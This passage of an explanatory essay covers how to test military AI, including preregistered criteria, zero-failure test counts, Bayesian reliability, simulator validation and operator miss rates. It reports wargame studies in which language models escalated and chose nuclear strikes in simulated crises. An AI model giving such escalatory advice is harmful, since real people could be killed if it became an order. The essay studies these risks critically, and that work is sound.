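But phase targets usually measure technical progress, and a vehicle can finish a race without being safe near pedestrians. Heilmeier's questions also don't cover who may change an exam once a project is in trouble. A manager who has defended a programme for three years has an incentive to conclude that the original target was unrealistic.

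### Who may change a criterion

Anthropic faced this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023. The policy set transition criteria that required the company to have stronger safeguards in place if a model crossed a capability threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement those safeguards in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of the policy without the pause commitment.

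Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had been slow to act on safety, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

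Critics of Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy objected to the broken expectation that the company would keep its earlier commitments as much as to the new policy itself. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many of those commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he accepted that people could easily have thought it binding. A commenter on his post recalled employees saying that outsiders should hold the company to the policy.

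Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund at first criticised the 2026 change but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. The existing safeguards stayed in place, and the company promised regular public risk reports. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they note that the company largely assesses its own work.

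Anthropic's reasons may be sound, but it had to follow the rule and also decided when to change it, so outsiders have trouble telling a justified revision from a retreat. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the policies of twelve AI developers and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They recommend change logs that give reasons. Anthropic's policy page now links to marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0, which made the largest changes.

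A military programme will hear the same argument about an enemy instead of a rival company, and it should decide beforehand how to revise its criteria. Until data collection starts, the team can amend its plan by depositing a new version with reasons. After that, the old criterion should still apply to the current trial, and any new one should apply only to new data. Someone who isn't responsible for the programme's budget or schedule should approve any change and judge whether the system has met the criterion because, as Williams and Freund observe, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold when doing so would have costly consequences.

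A commander can still field a system that failed, because in wartime the alternative may be worse. The commander can leave the 95% threshold in place and sign a record stating that the system missed it, that the unit will use the system anyway, and why. If officials lower the threshold to 90% instead, later readers will see only that the system passed.

### Room for discovery and adaptation

Vaccaro argues that preregistration leaves room for exploration and only requires people to label it as such. Researchers sometimes object that fixed plans stifle discovery, since many important findings are unexpected, and Vaccaro accepts that concern. If evaluators notice during the trial that analysts miss wrong marks mostly on white pickups, they should report the pattern, say that they were not looking for it, and test it on new video under a new plan. If the pattern holds up, it will be more credible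 than if they had pretended to predict it.

A plan can also set rules in advance for changing the test. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers run a pilot and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy exceeds 90%. If analysts catch nearly all the planted errors in a rehearsal, the team testing the video program might switch to subtler ones. It would have to write the rule and prepare the subtler errors before the rehearsal, and keep the rehearsal results out of the final score.

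Even a good plan can contain a mistake, such as a formula that treats 20 marks by one analyst as marks from 20 people. The team should report both the planned analysis and the corrected one, and explain the difference. If only the corrected analysis gives a pass, the team should normally repeat the trial.

The requirement to set the evidence and decision rule in advance is stricter for favorable results than for unfavorable ones. If an engineer trying out the program finds that it labels ambulances as army trucks, nobody needs a preregistered trial before restricting its use. A false alarm leads to some delay and another check, whereas a false pass could give a commander a faulty program.

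## How many tests a claim needs

The number of tests a trial needs depends mainly on the claim's threshold and confidence level. Some claims need more tests than any programme could afford.

### The zero-failure rule

One of the five claims about the video program was that no mark can lead to an attack by itself. That claim depends on a gate, software that blocks each mark until an analyst confirms it. After tracing the gate's code, engineers might also try to force unconfirmed marks past it. No number of attempts can show that the gate never fails, so they set a limit p on its failure probability, such as 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 attempts.

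If the failure probability is p, the gate blocks a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and it blocks n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse gate has a smaller chance of doing so. To claim the limit with confidence C, the engineers need this chance to be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the *zero-failure rule*:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

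For p = 0.001 and C = 0.95, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the engineers need 2,995 attempts without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need 4,603. At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3/p, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many tests. To claim that a system marks a school as a barracks at most once in 10,000 proposals, a team would need 29,956 tests without such an error, more than twice the number of targets US forces struck in the first 38 days of Epic Fury.

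The claim about analysts needs far fewer tests because its limit is looser. Analysts may miss up to 5% of wrong marks, so p = 0.05, and 59 planted errors are enough if the analysts catch them all.

### The cost of allowing a failure

The zero-failure rule gives the smallest trial that could support a claim, but a good system can still fail it. A gate that fails once in 10,000 attempts is ten times better than it needs to be, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 attempts. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk.

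A plan can lower the producer's risk by allowing a failure and adding tests. If it allows one failure, the condition becomes:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

For the same limit and confidence, n rises to about 4,740, and the better gate would pass 92% of the time instead of 74%. The table shows the same trade-off for the analysts, assuming their true miss rate is 2% of wrong marks.

| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed | Chance that these analysts pass |
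|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |
| 8 | 286 | 88% |

In all four trials, analysts who miss 5% of errors have just under a 5% chance of wrongly passing. A team that can test analysts on only 59 errors therefore isn't taking more risk with civilians, but it will probably fail analysts who are good enough.

### Claims that are too strong to test

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, it would need about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries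 are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies day and night would wait about 114,000 years on average to see the first failure.

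Butler and Finelli examined three of several apparent ways around this. Testers can run some systems faster than real life. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so this doesn't shorten its testing. The gate in the video program is closer to the one-input-a-day system. An analyst reviews at most 30 marks an hour, but a script that made one attempt a second could finish 2,995 attempts in 50 minutes.

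Another approach is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

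Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that testers can't establish independence at such low failure rates. Even if joint failures were a thousand times more common than calculated, a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

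They concluded that engineers must either relax such requirements or give up confirming them by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. An observer with no other knowledge who watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can give only even odds that it will run another 1,000 without failing.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had since made very large simulated tests possible, though simulators raise their own doubts. They also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which nobody can validate software. The limit depends on the system and on what other evidence exists.

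### What a design argument can contribute

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except the miles it has driven. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected in December 2025 that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in the car before it reaches the road. *Bayesian inference* can include that confidence. An assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the tests, and updates it with the results. But few assessors could justify a complete prior.

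*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an alternative called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, then calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with that part.

Suppose the engineers can justify a probability q that the gate never fails, perhaps because its code is short and they have a mathematical proof that it is correct. They make no assumption about how often it fails if it isn't perfect. A failure probability below p would make the claim true, and one far above p would probably have shown up in the tests. The worst case is therefore a failure probability just above p, where the claim is false but the tests are least likely to expose it. A gate like this passes n tests with probability of almost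 (1 − p)ⁿ, and a perfect gate always passes. By Bayes' theorem, the engineers' confidence in the claim after n tests without failure is at least:

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ)

| Prior probability q that the gate never fails | Tests without failure for 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 747 |
| 80% | 1,558 |
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 10% | 5,140 |

At q = 90%, the design argument reduces the 2,995 required tests by three-quarters. When q is below about 49%, the Bayesian method requires more tests than the zero-failure rule. This is possible because the two methods define "confidence" differently, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Under the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence means that a system worse than the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. In the Bayesian method,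 confidence is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior q and the test results. A commander probably wants the second figure, but it is only as reliable as q.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied a related formula to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. They used a prior probability that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers, instead of assuming that it might be perfect. If that probability was 90%, the company needed 69 million miles without a death, and if it was 10%, it needed 476 million. Good evidence about the design can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, though the amount left is still large.

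The saving disappears if the gate fails even once, because the failure shows that the gate is not perfect and removes the confidence that the engineers gained from q. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, regard this as an advantage, because engineers who believed a system had no faults ought to withdraw it and investigate when it fails.

The method also doesn't suit the program's image recognition, which is bound to make some mistakes. Its q is therefore zero, and the formula gives zero confidence no matter how many tests are run. Zhao and colleagues suggest that designers put simple safety functions in separate software that doesn't use machine learning, where a high prior is easier to justify.

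The worst-case failure probability also depends on the claim, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. A commander might want to know the chance of getting through the next campaign without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that if q is 50% and the system has just completed a period as long as the campaign without failing, that chance is above 80% in the worst case, which occurs at a different failure probability from the one in the formula above. An assessor can't be cautious just by assuming that an imperfect system fails often, because a few successful tests would then seem to prove that the system is perfect.

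### Why the prior has to be earned

When an engineer chooses q = 90% because the design looks sound, the result still depends on the untested design argument. If the evidence justified only q = 50%, the 747 tests would give 68% confidence instead of 95%.

A record of similar projects is one possible basis for q. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use a standard formula in which n successes in n comparable projects give the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. To reach 90%, a developer would need eight flawless products in a row. The formula is generous, since it gives 50% to a developer with no record. Comparable projects are also hard to identify, and a product that has never failed may still contain a fault.

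Expert opinion is weaker evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Few software engineers see enough highly reliable systems for long enough to learn this way.

Researchers have proposed better foundations. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, uses the operating history of earlier, similar systems. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to test whether meeting a software standard justifies confidence that a program has no faults. But the basic records are often missing. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

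A military programme could start keeping such records for its own software. Someone outside the development team should set q and put it in the plan before the trial. The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice. If 500 successful rehearsals helped to justify q, they can't also count towards the 747 tests.

### When the tests are not independent

All these formulas assume that the tests are independent. Suppose ten analysts each review 20 planted errors. Some analysts are more careful than others, so one analyst's answers tend to be alike. If the correlation between two answers from the same analyst is 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. The 200 answers are then worth about 69 independent ones. If 100 analysts reviewed two errors each, the 200 answers would be worth about 182.

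Software tests can also be related, for example if a script keeps trying the same route past the gate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who suspects that each result tends to repeat the last. A long run of successes could then mean that the system is reliable, or that the tests are too easy or miss errors. In this model, further successes can eventually lower the assessor's confidence.

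If the system might be perfect, confidence instead levels off at about q/(q + d), where d is the prior probability that the results are related in this way. With q = 90% and d = 5%, that limit is 94.7%, so the engineers could not reach 95% however many tests they ran. They would do better to investigate the tests themselves, perhaps by putting known faults into a copy of the gate and checking that the script finds them.

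### When the test conditions or the scoring are wrong

Littlewood and Strigini stress that each kind of case must be as common in the tests as it will be in use. If conditions change, old results may support a claim less strongly than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company whose car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the safety claim there. The company then moves the car to another city. If it is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million, and if it is 80% sure, another 170 million. A weapon tested in Europe and sent to the tropics would raise the same problem.

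Even a representative sample can hide a dangerous group of cases. Suppose a tenth of the program's wrong marks are in towns, and analysts miss 30% of those but only 1% of the others. Overall they miss 3.9%, which is within the 5% limit. A random sample of 208 wrong marks would include only about 21 from towns. If the program is for use in towns, the plan needs a separate claim about them, tested on at least 59 wrong marks from towns. Requiring analysts to pass in every setting doesn't raise the chance of a false pass, but it makes good analysts less likely to pass.

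A benchmark average can also hide differences between groups. Kalra and Paddock's average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes motorcycles, whose rate is about 23. A driverless car that only matched this average would be more dangerous than human-driven vehicles other than motorcycles.

The calculations also assume that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only 80% of the gate's failures, they need 3,744 tests instead of 2,995. More tests don't help with failures they can't notice at all. If their answer key were the outdated map of Minab, for example, they would score a proposal to strike the girls' school as correct every time. Planted errors help because the testers know the truth about each one, but they cover only the kinds of error the testers thought to plant.

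To test a system against an enemy who looks for weaknesses, testers can count attacks, since a random sample of images can't represent such an enemy. If 29 independent attempts by skilled attackers all fail, the zero-failure rule supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of such attempts succeed. The claim should state how much skill, time and access the attackers had. It does not cover a better-equipped enemy, and if all the attackers tried the same trick, the 29 attempts may provide little more evidence than one.

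### Stopping a test early

During the Second World War, a US Navy officer complained to statisticians at Columbia University that weapons tests wasted ammunition. A test might require thousands of rounds, but an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred that the new shell was better or worse. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis worked on the problem and took it to their colleague Abraham Wald, who developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in 1943. In this method, testers check the evidence after every result and stop when it is strong enough. The work was at first restricted, and Wald published it in 1945.

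The analysts' test could compare a good miss rate of 2% with an unacceptable one of 5%. The team keeps a score equal to the probability of the results so far at a 2% miss rate divided by their probability at 5%. The score starts at 1. Each correct rejection multiplies it by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each miss multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. In a simple version of Wald's rule, the analysts pass if the score reaches 20 and fail if it falls to 0.2. Analysts whose true miss rate is 5% then have at most a one in 20 chance of passing, and those whose true rate is 2% have at most a one in five chance of failing.

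Analysts who catch every planted error pass after 97, and each miss adds about 30 more. On average, the test takes about 200 errors if the true miss rate is 2% and 110 if it is 5%, while a fixed trial with similar risks always takes 286. But a sequential test can occasionally run longer than a fixed one, so the team has to prepare extra errors and decide in advance what happens if those run out.

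Wald's test allows for repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one, but a fixed trial has no such safeguard. Suppose a team plans to test analysts on 59 errors and allow no misses, but the analysts miss one. The team extends the trial to 93 errors with one miss allowed and, after each further failure, to 124 with two, 153 with three and 181 with four. Each of these would be a valid trial if the team had chosen it beforehand. But analysts whose true miss rate is 5% would pass at one of the five points about 12% of the time, more than twice the risk that the report would state.

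### Making the claim fit the budget

Sometimes a team can't run as many tests as its claim needs. Suppose it can find only 40 convincing examples of civilian vehicles in towns that the program might mark as military. Even if analysts reject all 40 wrong marks, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that they miss at most 7.2% of wrong marks in towns. The team could instead keep the 5% limit and report 87% confidence.

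If neither claim would be good enough for the commander, the team should leave towns out of the operating envelope and switch the marks off there until it has more examples. The team should make this choice before the trial, like the rest of the plan.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that some systems may have to enter service under less stringent requirements. They want people to treat this openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, rather than overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

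## When simulated tests can count

A team that can't run enough real tests may be able to run millions of simulated ones. For the video program, a simulator could generate footage of desert roads with traffic, dust and changing light, and the team could count how often version 3.1 marks a civilian vehicle as military. That count would be accurate for the simulated desert, but the team would need other tests to show that it also holds for a real one.

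*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driverless cars. Engineers can become falsely confident when a simulator is more benign than reality, because it hides failures that would occur on the road. A harsher simulator produces false alarms, so they spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator.

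### Checking the simulator

The team begins by stating what the simulator is for. Footage realistic enough to measure the program's error rate might be useless for testing analysts, who could notice odd shadows that the program ignores.

The team then films real flights that the simulator's builders have not seen. The builders receive the conditions of each flight, such as the sun's angle and the vehicles on the road, and submit a predicted error rate before seeing the result. Nuclear engineers test reactor codes against experimental facilities in much the same way. If the builders saw the results first, they could adjust the simulated dust and lighting until the numbers matched, and the match would be poor evidence that the simulator can predict the next flight.

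The plan also fixes how close the predictions must be. Suppose each of 20 flights films 400 civilian vehicles, and the program wrongly marks 5% of them on average. Chance alone would move the observed rate by more than 2 percentage points on about one flight in 20, so even a perfect simulator would probably miss a 2-point tolerance on at least one flight. With a 3-point tolerance, the probability of a miss would be less than 10%. If 3 points is too loose for the decision, the team has to film more vehicles on each flight.

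The team should compare simulated and real flights one by one, because errors can cancel out in an average. A simulator that makes dust too hard for the program and low sun too easy might predict the overall rate well and still be wrong about both. If its predictions hold in clear air but fail in dust, the team can use the simulator only for clear air. The team also can't use it for night or towns, because there are no real flights in those conditions to compare.

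Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 94% of the driverless-car studies they reviewed reported some procedure for measuring the gap between simulation and reality or validating a way to reduce it, but only 61 of the 235 used more than one type of measure, such as sensor data and driving behaviour. Even those studies don't establish which differences between simulation and reality would change a test's verdict.

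### The Pentagon's rules for simulations

The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.102, 2024) covers simulations whose results replace live data in operational tests. Such a simulation must pass verification and validation and then receive accreditation, the official decision that it is good enough for a particular use. For operational testing, the service's test agency makes that decision.

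The manual requires most of the steps above. The test agency must set its acceptance criteria, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate, at the start of the process. Nobody may validate a simulation with the data used to create, fit or train it. The agency may accredit a simulation only for the part of the operating envelope where validation is complete, and a lack of live data may rule out accreditation for the rest. Testers must also calculate beforehand how much live data they need.

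Programmes may sometimes use physical laws to extrapolate beyond their live data. This makes sense for a missile's path, but no comparable law predicts how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar image. An AI programme can therefore extrapolate less than the manual's wording might suggest.

The manual leaves the numerical tolerance to each programme and doesn't require anyone to seal predictions before a live test. Its sequence of predicting, testing and then refining the simulation is sensible, but developers who use a flight to refine the simulation need new flights to validate it. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can waive the rule that a simulation must be accredited before the simulated runs that count.

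### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

A simulator that isn't accurate enough to replace real trials can still make them more informative. Suppose the program wrongly marks 6% of civilian vehicles on 40 real flights. In simulation, the rate is 5% for the same 40 flights and 4% across 10,000 flights drawn from the same range of conditions. The 40 flights were apparently about 1 percentage point harder than usual, so the team can lower its estimate from 6% to 5%. This adjustment can work even if the simulator's error rates are too high or too low overall, as long as they are higher for flights that are harder in reality.

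Statisticians call this method *control variates*. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots and driverless cars. Let F be the real result of a trial and G the simulated result for the same conditions. The estimate is:

mean of F + β × (mean of G over the extra simulated runs − mean of G over the real trials)

The example above used β = 1. If the team runs enough simulations to know the simulated average almost exactly, the variance of the estimate from n real trials is:

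(Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)) / n

The variance is smallest when β = Cov(F, G) / Var(G), and it then equals (1 − r²) Var(F) / n, where r is the correlation between real and simulated results. The real trials alone would give a variance of Var(F) / n, so adding simulation multiplies the variance by 1 − r².

| Correlation r | Variance that remains | Value of each real trial, in trials without simulation |
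|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 |

With only k extra simulated runs, r² in the formula becomes r² × k/(k + n). Luo and colleagues used 138 real drives through intersections and 781 extra simulated ones to estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle. Real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives without simulation. With unlimited simulation, each real drive could have been worth about 100, so the number of simulated runs limited the gain in precision. In a test of a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%.

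Simulation can save fewer real trials than the formula implies. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Using a related method, they saved just over 25% of real trials at a correlation of 0.72, where the formula gives 52%, and none when the correlation was close to zero. The savings were smaller partly because they used confidence intervals that are valid even for small samples. They warn that the intervals usually computed with control variates can miss the true value more often than the stated confidence allows. The team should therefore first check its method on artificial data where it knows the answer.

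### Faults that the simulator lacks

Suppose sunlight on a roof rack sometimes makes the program mark a pickup as a missile launcher, and the simulator doesn't model reflections. If this happens on one real flight in 1,000, there is a 96% chance that it happens on none of the 40 real flights. The correlation on those flights could still be 0.9, and a million simulated flights would contain no such error. The team would report a narrower range than before, and that range wouldn't account for the error.

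The formula's estimate would still be right on average if the team could repeat the whole trial many times, since about 4% of the trials would catch the fault. But the team runs the trial only once. The Pentagon's manual similarly distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error and doesn't shrink.

Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages and may miss safety problems in the rarest cases. It also can't shorten a zero-failure trial, because if the gate in the video program blocks every real attempt, the results don't vary and there is no correlation to calculate. The script that attacks the gate avoids much of this problem because it runs the gate's actual code and simulates only the inputs.

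Simulation is more useful for finding rare faults than for proving that none exist. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that uses simulated results to choose which real tests to run, without assuming that a simulated failure will also occur in the real system. A team could simulate thousands of flights, find the conditions in which the program does worst, and fly its real tests under those conditions. Flights chosen this way would overstate the average error rate, so the team should analyze them separately from the random sample.

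### Air Combat Evolution

Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme to develop AI that can fly dogfights, moved from simulation to real aircraft in stages. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, software from eight teams competed in a simulator. The winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator, which he flew wearing a virtual-reality headset. The software received exact data on its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from imperfect sensors. It also relied on head-on gun attacks, which pilots may not practise in training because of the risk of collision.

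DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022 developers loaded AI software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew it several times over several days. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team made 21 flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or about 4,800 per flight. The total shows that the software needed a lot of work after it left the simulator, but it doesn't measure the reality gap, because some changes may have added abilities instead of correcting what the simulator got wrong.

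In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 and came within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* adds that the safety pilots on board never had to take over, and that officials did not disclose who won.

| Stage | What was real | Claim that the public evidence supports |
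|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | The human pilot | The software could beat one experienced pilot in that simulator, under its rules |
| December 2022 | The aircraft and the air | AI software could control a full-size fighter in flight |
| September 2023 | The aircraft, the air and a crewed opponent | AI software could manoeuvre near another fighter without the safety pilots taking over |

If all 21 flights had tested the same version under similar conditions, the zero-failure rule would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that safety pilots have to take over on at most 13% of flights. But engineers updated the software overnight and flew the new version the next morning. That is a good way to develop software, but it produces little evidence about any one version.

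DARPA's *ACE* page dates the demonstrations to 2023 and 2024. The Air Force has since turned to purpose-built uncrewed fighters, and its first two prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, flew in August and October 2025. The X-62A flights are a reason to expect that AI can fly these aircraft too, but as of 2026 this is a design argument, because the new fighters have different airframes and software.

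### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also used simulation to study what language models might advise in a crisis. The best-known early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now long out of date. Each model played all eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback.

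Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral, running each set-up ten times. Lowering the setting that controls randomness reduced the average escalation score by 48%, and asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted reduced it by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature, but one small model in one game is weak evidence for that. Their results do show that a finding about escalation applies to a model together with its settings and instructions.

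*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models as rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may have contributed to the difference. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

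Other test designs give very different results. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put each of 9,514 multiple-choice prompts to eight models, including GPT-5.2, five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. A single answer isn't comparable with a whole game, which offers many chances to escalate, but the contrast suggests that the set-up strongly affects the results.

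Jensen and colleagues also measured how stable the answers were across five runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. The models chose such options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. The roughly 380,000 answers come from 151 scenarios, so they are better evidence of how consistent the models are than of how they would respond to the range of crises a government might face.

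These experiments are direct evidence about the models but much weaker evidence about people. A developer who claimed that one of the eight models gives stable advice on escalation would have to explain why it changes its answer when asked again. A critic of Payne's study argues in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that it shows how language models behave in games but reveals little about nuclear crises between humans.

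To use models as stand-ins for officers, researchers would have to check them like any other simulator, by testing whether they predict what officers do in exercises the researchers haven't seen. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, so they would have been poor substitutes. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so their data can't show whether a group of officers would be more consistent than the models.

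In a real headquarters, a model's recommendation would go to people who could reject it, ask for another or never read it. The experiments that use only models leave those people out, so they can't show how often a bad recommendation would become an order.

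## Testing the operators together with the system

The assurance that a human will catch the machine's mistakes is a design argument about people, and it needs its own evidence.

### The rate of undetected errors

An error gets through when the system makes it and the operator misses it:

P(undetected error) = P(system errs) × P(operator misses the error | system errs)

The last factor is the operators' miss rate. Suppose the video program wrongly marks 5% of civilian vehicles as military. If analysts miss 5% of those wrong marks, 25 in every 10,000 civilian vehicles reach the commander marked as military. If they miss 40%, 200 do.

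An analyst's overall accuracy can't replace the miss rate. Suppose two analysts each review 1,000 marks, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks rejected | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Correct marks confirmed | 950 of 950 | 855 of 950 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong marks that reach the commander | 50 | 5 |

Analyst A confirms everything, and scores higher only because most marks are correct.

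An analyst's accuracy without the program also can't substitute for testing the two together. Suppose the program mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones, and an analyst working alone mistakes 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 5 vehicles in 1,000. But dust that causes the program's errors may also mislead the analyst. If the analyst misjudges 60% of the vehicles that the program gets wrong and 7.4% of the rest, the analyst's overall error rate is still 10%, but both are wrong about 30 vehicles in 1,000. The separate accuracy scores for Maven and human analysts likewise don't show how often both make the same mistake.

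Seeing the program's answer can also change the analyst's judgement. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automation more than its performance justifies. It can lead an analyst to confirm a wrong mark (an error of commission) or to overlook a tank because the program didn't mark it (an error of omission). A trial that plants only wrong marks can't measure errors of omission.

### Patriot and the Boeing 737 MAX

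During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot missile-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

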